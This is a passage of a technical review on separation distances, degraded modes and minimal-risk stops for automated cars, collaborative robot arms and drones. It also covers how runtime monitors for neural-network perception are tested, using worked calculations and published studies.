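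*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out further limits of IEEE 2846. The standard has no procedure for checking conformity, does not prescribe how the automated car itself should behave, and does not guarantee that two conforming cars are safe with each other. Two manufacturers could both follow it and have their cars keep very different distances from other cars.

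### Robots: speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring lets a robot arm work near people without a fence, provided it can always stop before a person reaches it. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016 for robots that share space with people. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives it as

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

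Sp is the protective separation distance. Sh is how far the person moves towards the robot while it reacts and stops, Sr is how far the robot moves while reacting, and Ss is its stopping distance. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the person's speed isn't measured, the calculation uses 1.6 m/s, according to the sensor survey *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021).

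The main robot safety standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, has absorbed the specification and moved the distance formulas to a binding annex, according to a comparison of the old and new texts in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The new edition also requires the instruction handbook to state stopping distances and the number of people the monitoring allows for.

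The table compares an example arm at a full speed of 1.5 m/s and at 0.25 m/s, the standard's maximum for "reduced speed". The arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at a constant 3.75 m/s². The allowances for reach and position errors total 30 centimetres, and the worker's speed is the default 1.6 m/s.

| Term | At 1.5 m/s | At 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's approach (Sh) | 80 cm | 26.7 cm |
| Robot while reacting (Sr) | 15 cm | 2.5 cm |
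| Robot while stopping (Ss) | 30 cm | 0.8 cm |
| Reach and position errors (C + Zd + Zr) | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Protective separation distance | 155 cm | 60 cm |

When a worker stands one metre away to load parts, an arm that can only run at full speed must stop, but one that can slow down can keep working. Most of the reduction in the required distance comes from the term for the worker's movement, because a slower arm stops sooner and the worker has less time to approach.

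The arm doesn't have to slow to 0.25 m/s. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) inverts the rule to give the highest speed at which the robot may move towards a person at a given distance. For the example arm, the limit at one metre is 0.84 m/s. If the worker spends ten minutes of every hour at that distance, the arm can do the equivalent of more than five minutes of full-speed work in that time.

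A simpler method reduces the robot's speed linearly between two boundaries as a person approaches. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed while the warning field is clear, slows as a person moves through it, and stops when the person enters the protective field. With boundaries at 1.55 and 0.46 metres, the example arm would move at 0.74 m/s when a person is one metre away, safely below the limit.

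A separate method, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits its force and pressure, with values for 29 regions of the body.

### Drones: buffers around the flight area

The rule for drones protects people outside the area where the drone has permission to fly. European operators define three zones as part of SORA, the standard risk assessment for drone flights. The drone is meant to stay in the first zone, the flight geography. If it strays into the second, the contingency volume, it must brake or turn back. If it leaves that zone too, the operator or an automatic system ends the flight, and the drone should come down within the third zone, the ground risk buffer.

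A multirotor brakes by tilting backwards. If it tilts by an angle φ and holds its height, it slows at g·tan φ, where g is 9.81 m/s². With speed v and delay t, the contingency volume must therefore be at least this wide:

S = vt + v²/(2g·tan φ) + E

E is the sum of the position errors. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, a commercial tool based on a guide from the German aviation authority, uses the same terms. For a drone at 10 m/s with a one-second delay, a 30-degree tilt and 7 metres of position error, the width is 10 + 8.8 + 7, or about 26 metres, and at 20 m/s it is 62 metres.

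The ground risk buffer begins at the outer edge of this volume. Suppose the motors fail there at height h. The drone falls for √(2h/g) seconds and keeps moving forward, so without air resistance or wind it lands

v√(2h/g)

beyond the edge. From a height of 100 metres, that is 45 metres at 10 m/s, or 90 metres at 20 m/s.

A simpler starting point is the 1-to-1 principle in *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. It makes the buffer as wide as the drone's flying height. For a drone at 100 metres, this covers a ballistic fall at forward speeds of up to 22 m/s. The rule is less cautious near the ground, where a drone flying at 15 m/s and a height of 25 metres could land 34 metres away, outside its 25-metre buffer. Operators may propose a different value if they can justify it, and EASA training slides (2023) list wind, delays, parachute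 behaviour and aircraft performance as factors in a more accurate one. A fixed-wing drone may glide after its engine fails, and with a glide ratio of 10 it could travel a kilometre from a height of 100 metres. The UK CAA's *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area* therefore names glide ratio as a detail applicants may need to supply.

A parachute softens a drone's impact but widens the area where it may land. Without a parachute or air resistance, a drone falling from 100 metres would hit the ground at more than 44 m/s. With a parachute that lowers it at 5 m/s in a wind of 8 m/s, it would land at about 9 m/s, including its sideways speed. But the descent would take 20 seconds, and the wind would carry it 160 metres, 60 metres beyond the 1-to-1 buffer. The distance it flies while the parachute opens adds to this drift. EASA tells operators to recalculate the buffer if they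 add a parachute.

Drones can also fly closer to populated areas if they fly lower and more slowly. *Operational Permit* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company flyXdrive planned flights of an 8-kilogram tilt-wing drone over the German state of Saxony. At 25 m/s and up to 110 metres high, the drone had to stay about 320 metres from any populated area. The company defined two further flight areas with a height limit of 60 metres and lower speed limits, which reduced the clearance to about 160 and 80 metres. In the area with the lowest speed limit, the drone had to hover on its motors rather than fly on its wings, which used more energy and shortened its range.

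### Sensitivity to assumed braking, human speed and wind

A few assumptions determine most of the distance in all three rules. If a car assumes it can brake at 6 m/s² and keeps the 22-metre gap, but a wet road allows only 4 m/s², it hits a hard-braking leader at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). Increasing the response time from half a second to one second lengthens the 40.4-metre gap to 56.5 metres.

For the robot arm at full speed, the worker's approach accounts for more than half of the distance. A worker running at 3 m/s would raise the requirement from 1.55 to 2.25 metres, and one known to be standing still would lower it to 0.75 metres. The robot's stopping data can matter just as much. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives a distance of 0.236 metres for a robot moving at 5 m/s, before allowing for reach and the person's position error. The calculation uses a stopping distance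 of 5 centimetres and a stopping time of 0.1 seconds, but an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in that time travels 25 centimetres. The total also seems to omit a 5-centimetre error in the robot's position, which is listed among the inputs. With both corrections, the distance is 0.49 metres, about twice the printed figure.

Supporters of RSS reply that someone has to choose these values and that the choice should be public. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, with different values for human and automated drivers and for wet or icy roads. The formula also shows exactly which assumptions a car's planner uses, which is hard to discover when the planner is learned. These are good reasons to write the assumptions down. But a regulator who sets B at 8 m/s² cannot stop a sports car from braking harder, so the official value may determine who is responsible for a crash without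 preventing it.

Robot and drone rules let users replace some default values with their own. Robot designers can use a measured human speed instead of the formula's default, and drone operators can use the characteristics of their own aircraft. flyXdrive's drone can tilt by 40 degrees, more than the 30 assumed in the German guide, but it has less spare thrust than the guide assumes. The company adjusted both values, although only the change in tilt shortens the braking distance. Wind is harder to specify because it changes during a flight. The parachute drift grows from 160 to 240 metres when the wind speed rises from 8 to 12 m/s.

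### Needless stops

If designers responded to this uncertainty by assuming the worst, the machine would be much less useful. In the first example, a car designed for a leader that can stop instantly needs a gap of 65.4 metres. With that gap, a lane of five-metre cars travelling at 20 m/s could carry about 1,000 cars an hour, compared with about 1,600 at 40.4 metres and 2,700 at 22.0 metres. Other drivers would also keep moving into the large gaps, and the automated car would have to brake each time.

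Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and use the parameters to control it. They argue that an automated car can use less cautious values than a human driver because it usually reacts faster and brakes more effectively. With a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the gap shrinks to 13.7 metres. This solves the problem in front of the car, but a person following closely behind may not be able to brake as quickly. RSS makes the following driver responsible for the gap behind, but the car's passengers could still be hurt in a collision.

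In factories, designers often run a robot at one constant speed that is safe in the most restrictive situation. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that this lengthens each work cycle, and proposes locating people with neural networks so that the robot can speed up when they are far enough away. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that continuously compute everywhere the robot and the person could be. With continuous measurements of the person's pose, the robot can keep working with someone only about 20 centimetres away.

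This is a convincing solution to needless stops, but it makes the arm's safety depend on more complicated sensing. A light curtain only has to detect something crossing a line, but a system that lets the arm work 20 centimetres from a person must locate that person's hands. An error of 10 centimetres would use up half the distance.

### Objects the machine never detects

Like the safety proofs, the rules for cars and robots only work for objects the machine has detected. In the robot formula, the terms C and Zd allow for a person detected late or in slightly the wrong place, but not for one missed entirely.

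Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that sensing is a separate problem and that redundancy can solve it. They want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect every object. They claim that engineers could then test each subsystem against a much easier target, so about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could support an overall target of one fatality per billion hours. As a simplified example, if each subsystem dangerously misses an object about once in 30,000 hours and the misses are independent, both miss the same object about once in a billion hours.

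The argument depends heavily on the two subsystems failing independently. If one in a hundred of the first subsystem's misses has a cause that also makes the second miss, such as heavy spray, the combined rate is about 300 times the target. Showing from recorded data that such shared causes are far rarer than that would take much more driving than testing each subsystem separately.

Industrial arms can rely partly on simple sensors that meet strict reliability requirements. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard links speed and separation monitoring to such requirements more explicitly than the 2016 specification did. Such sensors work best in a fixed cell, where designers know the entrances and can keep the scanner's view clear.

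The operator plans the drone's buffer on a map before the flight, so the drone does not need to detect people, but the plan can miss anyone the map does not show. Baader and colleagues found that official German map data was too incomplete for reliable flight planning, and they had to look for missing buildings in satellite images, which could also be out of date. EASA allows operators to correct population maps with satellite imagery, site inspections or local knowledge if the authority accepts the evidence. These checks can find a missing house but cannot account for hikers who arrive after the inspection.

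## Degraded modes between full operation and a stop

The distance rules for cars, robots and drones assume working brakes, motors and sensors. A fault does not always require a stop. A car that has lost its long-range sensor can still drive safely at a lower speed, and a drone that has lost its radio link can often fly home.

### Keeping the task or ending it

Zheng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of response with different mathematical goals. A task-preserving response must keep the machine within a safe set, while a task-ending response must bring it to a minimal risk condition in finite time.

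Let σ stand for the machine's current situation, such as "long-range sensor lost". Each situation has its own set of safe states S_σ, its own recoverable set R_σ and its own law of motion f_σ, because a fault can change what the machine must avoid as well as how it responds to a command. A task-preserving response requires that for every state x in R_σ there is a command u such that

f_σ(x, u) is in R_σ

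In words, the machine always has at least one command that keeps it recoverable, so it can carry on indefinitely.

For a task-ending response, let Q_σ be the set of states that count as a minimal risk condition, and x_k the state after k checks. There must be a finite number K such that

x_k is in S_σ for every k ≤ K, and x_k is in Q_σ for every k ≥ K

The machine must stay safe on the way to Q_σ, reach it within a limited number of steps and then remain there. A car that keeps circling the block slowly after a fault may meet the task-preserving condition for hours without meeting this one. Zheng and colleagues note that current designs rarely connect the formal target to the legal definitions of a minimal risk condition. Even with a proof that a car reaches Q_σ, someone has to decide whether a live traffic lane belongs in that set.

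A fault can also shrink the recoverable set while the machine is near the set's edge. Suppose a car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². If its sensors cover 150 metres, it can stop for a stationary obstacle from 118 km/h. If the long-range sensor fails and the others cover only 60 metres, the limit drops to 72 km/h. Suppose the car is travelling at 118 km/h when the sensor fails. It has already checked the next 150 metres, so if it brakes promptly, only something that enters the road afterwards can endanger it. But if it takes a second to notice the fault, it hits a stationary obstacle 151 metres ahead at about 16 m/s, even under full braking. Zheng and colleagues criticise many published methods for assuming that the machine detects a fault instantly, when real faults are often gradual or ambiguous.

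### Steps for a road vehicle

At 72 km/h the car is slower than most lorries on a motorway, so it next leaves at an exit and continues on ordinary roads. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, cite earlier proposals for such restricted operational design domains, including one that lets a car drive more slowly in freezing conditions. If the car cannot continue even there, it pulls over, and if it cannot pull over, it stops in its lane.

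The times in the table are illustrative. The exit is assumed to be 5 kilometres away, and the car drives there at 60 km/h. The pull-over is assumed to start at 30 m/s, with ten seconds for changing lanes plus the time needed to brake gently at 2 m/s².

| Step | Effect on the trip | What must still work | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | Continues | Steering, brakes, drive, power and computing, with spares; sensors adequate for the lower speed | Rest of the trip |
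| Smaller area | Continues, perhaps by another route | The same, and positioning good enough to stay inside the area | Rest of the trip |
| Leave the motorway | Continues or ends after the exit | Steering, brakes, drive, power, computing, forward and side sensors | About 5 minutes |
| Pull over | Ends | Steering, brakes, power, computing, sensors that cover the shoulder | About 25 seconds |
| Stop in lane | Ends | Brakes, and steering if the road bends | About 5 to 10 seconds |

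ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of stop in a traffic lane. In a straight stop the car only brakes, and in an in-lane stop it also steers to follow the lane. A straight stop from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, that moves the car 2.5 metres sideways relative to the lane, into the next lane or off the road. ISO's website still listed the part of the standard on shoulder stops as a committee draft.

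A vehicle does not have to go through every step in order. In BSI's examples, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault may move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner might halt immediately. The shuttle can no longer sense what is ahead, and at its speed a sudden stop does little harm.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational hardware

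In a fail-safe design, the loss of a part leads to a safe state without any further action. For example, springs close a robot arm's brakes when the power fails. A fail-operational design keeps a function going after a fault, at least long enough to complete the next step. A car on a motorway needs fail-operational steering because it must still be able to steer to the shoulder after a fault.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that the capabilities a vehicle must keep after a fault depend on the fault and on whether the vehicle is meant to continue or only to reach a minimal risk condition. For example, if the backup computers, sensors and actuators draw one kilowatt, a 25-second pull-over uses about 7 watt-hours and a five-minute drive to the exit uses about 83. The energy in the reserve battery therefore determines which of these maneuvers the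 car can still complete.

Losing a spare also makes it riskier to continue, even though the car drives as well as before. Suppose the car has two steering motors and one fails. If the other fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance of losing it is about 0.7 in a million during the pull-over, about 8 in a million during the drive to the exit, and 200 in a million during two more hours on the motorway. A designer can use such figures to decide how far the car may go on one motor. Kröger and Brettin find that the regulations do not specify how to handle this kind of partial failure, and give the loss of a spare power supply as their example.

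The calculation leaves out common-cause failures. Kröger and Brettin suggest guarding against them by giving duplicated parts different designs, as the nuclear industry does with emergency generators. Zheng and colleagues mention Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT, which has redundant braking and steering, but warn that duplicated parts add weight and expense, and that the logic for switching between them can fail.

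A fallback that needs fewer parts is cheaper. Zheng and colleagues describe a "blind safe stop" that Jonasson and colleagues tested in 2020. It lets a car that has lost all external positioning follow its last planned path for a short distance, using only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors, but a one-degree heading error puts the car 1.7 metres off course after 100 metres.

### Stopping an arm or a warehouse vehicle

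A robot arm or warehouse vehicle usually slows down first, then makes a protective stop if a person comes too close. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop.

In a category 0 stop, the controller cuts power to the motors immediately and mechanical brakes halt the machine. Only the brakes have to work, but the arm may leave its planned path as it comes to rest. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the machine under control, and the controller cuts the power once the machine has stopped. The arm from the earlier example, which moves at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 3.75 m/s², takes 0.4 seconds to stop, and its motors, drives and power supply must keep working for that time. A sensible design adds a timer that cuts the power after, say, half a second even if the arm is still moving.

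A category 2 stop also brakes under control but leaves the power on, so the motors hold the arm in place. The sensors that confirm the arm is still must keep working while the person is there. An emergency-stop button must trigger category 0 or 1, but a protective stop may use category 2 if a safety-rated function monitors the standstill. Leaving the power on saves time when people approach often. If a worker steps in 60 times an hour and each restart from category 1 takes five seconds, restarts take up five minutes of every hour.

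A category 0 stop may brake a warehouse vehicle hard enough to throw a tall pallet off its forks, so a controlled stop is better as long as the drives work.

Some faults affect more than one vehicle. If a person walks into an area reserved for vehicles, a supervisor can stop the vehicles in that zone and let the rest of the warehouse continue. If the shared map or the central planner fails, the whole fleet may have to stop. The fleet must also be able to stop when the radio network is down, so designers can make each vehicle brake when a regular permission signal fails to arrive. With a timeout of half a second, a vehicle at 1.2 m/s travels 60 centimetres before it starts to brake. During a fire alarm, a vehicle should clear any fire door or escape route before it stops, because halting there creates a new danger.

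### An inspection drone that loses its link

A drone's steps are to hold its position, return to base, land at an alternate site, descend at once and, as a last resort, open a parachute. The table shows these steps for a multirotor inspecting a bridge at a height of 60 metres, 1.2 kilometres from its base. The thresholds are examples, and an operator would have to replace them with values from flight tests.

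| Loss | Trigger | Action | Who decides | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | No valid message for 3 seconds | Back away from the bridge, hold for 30 seconds, then fly the planned route home | Onboard software, under a plan the remote pilot approved before take-off | Link stable for 10 seconds and the pilot orders the inspection to resume |
| Satellite positioning as well | Estimated position error above 5 metres for 1 second | Fly by camera to an alternate site 200 metres away; if the cameras cannot guide it, descend | Onboard software, because it cannot reach the pilot | Error below 3 metres for 30 seconds and agreement with the cameras; the drone may then fly home but not resume the inspection |
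| Battery margin as well | Charge below the amount needed to reach the alternate site and land, plus a reserve | Descend at once to the clearest ground in view | Onboard software | None in the air; a technician checks the drone and the pilot authorizes a new flight |

The battery limits how long the drone can wait for its link. With an airspeed of 10 m/s and a headwind of 4 m/s, it needs 200 seconds to fly home and another 20 to descend at 3 m/s. On a battery that lasts 30 minutes, the trip uses about 12% of the charge. If the operator wants a reserve of 15%, the drone must leave at 27%, compared with 23% in still air, so a fixed threshold that ignores the wind would send it home too late.

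Each step should also depend on less than the one before. A flight home needs positioning and several minutes of power, whereas a descent needs working motors and a height sensor. But a drone that cannot measure its movement over the ground drifts with the wind as it descends. In 20 seconds, a 6 m/s wind can carry it up to 120 metres, twice the width of a 1-to-1 ground risk buffer. A downward camera can correct the drift if the ground has enough visible detail. The parachute needs neither motors nor positioning, but it should have its own power supply and trigger, since the fault that makes it necessary may have disabled the main computer. A radio jammer can disable the link and satellite positioning together, in which case the drone goes straight to the second row.

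Another lost-link procedure preserves more of the task. Zheng and colleagues describe a method from Singletary and colleagues (2022) in which the aircraft keeps following the pilot's last command, changing it only as much as needed to stay within its geofence. The method suits a brief dropout. It would be safe beside a bridge only if the geofence also excluded the bridge.

Several monitors may require different manoeuvres at once. A drone with a low battery may need to take the shortest way home while the geofence monitor requires a turn away from a school. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* presents a NASA design that compares the consequences of each violation and follows the monitor for the most serious one. It can therefore put protecting people before saving the aircraft, and safety before the mission. A second switch handles cases in which the aircraft's own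 data or equipment is no longer reliable, so that the other safety monitors keep working during an emergency.

### Conditions for returning to normal operation

The drone steps down after three seconds without a link but needs ten seconds of stable contact to step back up, a gap called hysteresis. Suppose a car slows down when visibility falls below 100 metres and speeds up as soon as it rises above 100. If the measurement fluctuates by ten metres around that threshold, the car changes speed over and over. If the car waits to speed up until visibility has stayed above 150 metres for ten minutes, small fluctuations have no effect. Zheng and colleagues also describe a filter that adjusts its safety margin continuously as the machine's uncertainty changes. This avoids abrupt switching but becomes unsafe if the machine underestimates its uncertainty.

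Another reason to demand more evidence for a return than for a departure is that the fault report is itself evidence of a fault. Suppose a self-test passes 99% of healthy sensors and also 5% of faulty ones, because some faults come and go. If one sensor in 10,000 is faulty at the start of a trip, a pass leaves a chance of about 5 in a million that the sensor is faulty. If a monitor has reported a fault and half of such reports are genuine, a single pass still leaves a chance of almost 5%. The sensor would have to pass four times in a row to reduce that chance to 6.5 in a million. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but a loose connector that fails when the car vibrates may pass every test while the car is parked.

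The rules differ on who must confirm that a vehicle can return to operation. Kröger and Brettin explain that under the EU's 2022 regulation, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition after self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. The 2024 ISO standard always requires human interaction. Kröger and Brettin find that neither gives a detailed procedure, and that nothing specifies what to do when the cause persists.

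They list almost 30 reasons for a fallback and worked through five of them in brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts, so their results show which decisions are possible but not how often each occurs. Many of the sequences ended with the car moving again temporarily, sometimes with part of its system still defective. If the car has stopped in a motorway lane, moving to the shoulder may be much safer than waiting. But the connection to the remote operator may drop halfway, the car may swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers may not expect a stationary car to move. If the car has stopped on a hard shoulder, the operator may reasonably leave it there even after it has fully recovered, because rejoining fast traffic is itself risky. The evidence needed before a car moves therefore depends on where it has stopped as well as on what failed.

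### When an operator withdraws its whole service

A storm can push every driverless car in a city towards the limits of its operational design domain at the same time. If each car then carries out its own fallback, many may stop at once. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists a case from Austin in 2024 in which several driverless cars pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. The operator can avoid this by withdrawing the fleet while the roads are still passable.

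Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, restricted its service repeatedly in 2026, though not always in time. In Atlanta on 20 May, an empty car stopped in deep water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities over severe weather threats*. Waymo halted service there and two days later extended the pause to four Texas cities based on forecasts. Nashville brought the total to six, as AccuWeather reported in *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). The company said it monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather, and was limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur. It also paused motorway trips to improve how its cars handle construction zones, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*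 (2026). This was a milder step than a full pause, because outside the six cities the cars could still use city streets.

Waymo paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area twice within a week in November. On 18 November it suspended service during heavy rain; that day, one of its cars blocked a flooded intersection and another stood disabled on a flooded road, as CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. On 23 November it stopped service at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms and after several days of talks with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

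The earlier start matters because a fleet needs time to leave the road. If passengers need up to 25 minutes to finish their rides and the cars another 15 to reach a depot, the operator must decide 40 minutes before the streets flood. The Atlanta storm showed that official warnings cannot be the only trigger. Some pauses based on forecasts will turn out to be unnecessary, and people who rely on the service will have to go without it during those pauses.

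Waymo's stated conditions for resuming service are the right kind. For the 18 November pause, they covered current road conditions and the forecast, and after the later pause the company planned to resume gradually. But the press accounts include no rainfall or water-level threshold and do not identify who approves the restart. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a pause came too late or ended too soon, so as far as the public can tell, the pauses fall short of governed degradation. Regulators can also impose a reduced operating area, as California did that same week by barring Waymo's cars from freeways.

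### Whether a stop in a live lane counts

SAE's standard J3016 defines a minimal risk condition much as the EU does, and does not specify where the vehicle must stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the definition and adds that a stop is not a safe state if its risk is above the accepted level. The dispute is over whether such a stop should still be called a minimal risk condition.

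The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) argues that a vehicle should sometimes stop in its lane. Parking outside the lane is preferable, but a controlled stop in the lane may be the best or only option if an axle breaks, the road is flooded or sensors severely conflict. The consortium wants every vehicle to be able to make such a stop throughout a trip, and to stay stationary afterwards without power. UNECE's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* similarly lists a stop in the lane as a possible end state, alongside stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

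A 2022 blog post from Stanford CIS, a law school centre on technology, proposes two terms. The "attainable" condition is the best the automated system can manage in its present state, and the "expected" condition is what a working system should manage, given the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks the road, stopping in the lane meets both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors the car needs to find the shoulder, stopping in the lane is attainable but not expected, and the automated system has failed.

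The main argument of Bryant Walker Smith's post *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* concerns how SAE's levels of automation apply to the cars that stopped in San Francisco during a power outage. At level 3 a person must be ready to take over, whereas at level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If whatever state the system happens to reach counts as that condition, any car that can brake to a halt qualifies for level 4, and the distinction between the levels disappears. Smith argues that when a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, and waits there for remote assistance, it arguably belongs at level 3.

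The two sides agree about broken axles and blocked roads. They differ over conflicting sensors and over a car that drains its reserve battery in slow traffic before it reaches the shoulder. The consortium accepts the outcome in both disputed cases as a minimal risk condition. Under the Stanford proposal, a car whose reserve is too small is still held to the same expectation and has failed to meet it.

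The proposal is hard to apply in practice, as its author concedes, because it requires a line between the automated system and the rest of the vehicle, and it is hard to say on which side a brake actuator belongs. The danger of driving a damaged car to the shoulder is a weaker objection, because the proposal changes how people classify a stop and does not require the car to move.

The stricter classification is more useful as evidence. In a hypothetical fleet with 1,000 fallbacks, 900 end on the shoulder, 60 in the lane because of a blocked road or broken axle, and 40 in the lane because the automated system lost its sensors or power. All 1,000 count as successes under the looser definition, but the last 40 count as failures under the stricter one. The success rate is then 96%, and engineers have 40 cases to investigate, even though stopping may have been the right decision at that moment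 in all of them.

In April 2026 SAE proposed UN guidance that moves towards a minimum standard. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would have automated systems aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their operating domain, whether or not they rely on a fallback user. Kröger and Brettin suggest going further and excluding roads from automated driving if a fallback there would end in an unacceptable position, even if the car can drive on them well. This could rule out automated driving on a long bridge without a shoulder.

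## Simulation, flight and service tests of runtime monitors

A car's runtime monitor can miss a sensor failure and so fail to slow the car, or it can slow the car unnecessarily by reporting a failure that hasn't occurred. A complete test report would give the number of runs, the result without the monitor, the number of interventions, the hazards missed and the nuisance triggers. Only one of the tests below, a road simulation, comes close to giving all five.

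### False alarms when hazards are rare

Suppose a monitor checks for danger ten times a second, and one check in a million raises a false alarm. The monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it raises 0.036 false alarms an hour, or about one every 28 hours. If a real hazard occurs once in 10,000 hours, the monitor raises 360 false alarms for each hazard, so only one alarm in 361 is genuine even if it detects every hazard.

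At that rate, a fleet of fifty warehouse vehicles working 16 hours a day would make about 29 needless stops each day. At ten seconds a stop, the fleet would lose about five minutes. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would make 360 needless interventions each day, some of them hard braking in fast traffic.

To get down to one false alarm per hazard, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only one of every 360 million checks. A designer can reduce false alarms by making the monitor wait for several alarms in a row before it acts. If one check in 100 raises a false alarm and the alarms are independent, three in a row occur about once in a million checks. The two extra checks take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 6 metres.

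Camera errors are rarely independent, though, because low sun or a wet lens affects many images in a row. If one false alarm in 100 marks the start of such a disturbance, the monitor intervenes 3.6 times an hour, a hundred times the rate calculated for independent alarms.

Testers can measure false alarms fairly quickly. If a monitor runs for 83 hours without a false alarm, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.036 an hour. Measuring missed hazards takes much longer, because 30 natural hazards would take 300,000 hours to occur. Testers therefore create hazards themselves, and the miss rate they measure applies only to the kinds they created.

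### Monitors for learned perception

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, lists four things a monitor can check: a neural network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs, and the state of the whole machine, such as its position relative to a geofence. The first three matter most when the network may have misread the scene.

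Input monitors usually check whether an image resembles the training data. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes conformal anomaly detection, in which engineers set aside some ordinary images and score each for strangeness. During operation, the monitor scores every new image and calculates the share of reserved images that are at least as strange. If it raises an alarm whenever that share is below 1%, about 1% of ordinary images will trigger it, which at ten images a second means 360 false alarms an hour. The monitor therefore needs to combine evidence from several images before it intervenes. Strangeness is also an imperfect sign of error, because the network may read a strange image correctly, or overlook a worker in a grey jacket against a grey wall in an image that looks normal.

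Another approach checks whether separate measurements agree. A GPS receiver needs four satellites to determine its position and the time, so with a fifth it can test whether all the signals fit a single position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts this test to a camera that guides an aircraft's landing. A neural network locates features in the image and estimates the uncertainty of each, and the monitor checks whether the features are consistent with one position of the aircraft. If one feature lies ten pixels from where the others imply, with an uncertainty of two pixels, something is wrong. But if the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, all the features may shift together and still agree. Comparing the position with a different kind of sensor, such as GPS, could catch that error.

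A monitor can also compare successive outputs. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s cannot move 10 metres sideways in one second, so a jump of that size in the estimated position must be an error. An estimate that never changes is also suspicious because the camera may have frozen, but neither check catches an error that grows slowly.

### Camera-guided taxiing

Several research groups have tried runtime monitors on aircraft that taxi along a painted centreline. Boeing's experimental neural network TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it, and a controller steers using those estimates. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) provides a baseline without a monitor. The researchers ran more than 4,000 simulations, varying the time of day, cloud and rain, and starting the aircraft up to 8 metres from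 the line and up to 30 degrees off course. TaxiNet met the tracking requirement in 55.2% of the runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) added a guard that monitors TaxiNet's neuron values. They extracted rules linking certain patterns in these values to position errors above 1 metre or angle errors above 5 degrees. If an image triggers a rule, the system takes another image, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive failures. Of 11,108 test images, 82.1% passed the guard. The counts below are derived from the published heading results, which classify the aircraft's angle as straight, turned one way or turned the other.

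| TaxiNet's heading class | Images passed | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6,935 | 840 |
| Wrong | 2,190 | 1,143 |

The guard let through about two-thirds of the images with a wrong heading class, and 42% of its rejections were unnecessary. Accuracy rose from 70% on all images to 76% on those it accepted. The test is somewhat unfair to the guard, because a small error near a class boundary counts as wrong even if it is below the 5 degrees the guard was built to catch. Still, a guard that misses this many errors could not be the only protection against a wrong heading.

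Păsăreanu and colleagues then put these error rates into a probabilistic model of the aircraft and its controller. In this model, the guard lowered the chance of straying more than 8 metres from the line or turning more than 35 degrees, and the chance of an abort was very small. However, the model treats each image as independent, with a 17.9% chance of rejection, so the probability of three rejections in a row is only 0.6%. On a real taxiway, the next image shows the same concrete in the same light and may well be rejected for the same reason. The model also assumes that conditions in service match those in the test images, a limitation Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge.

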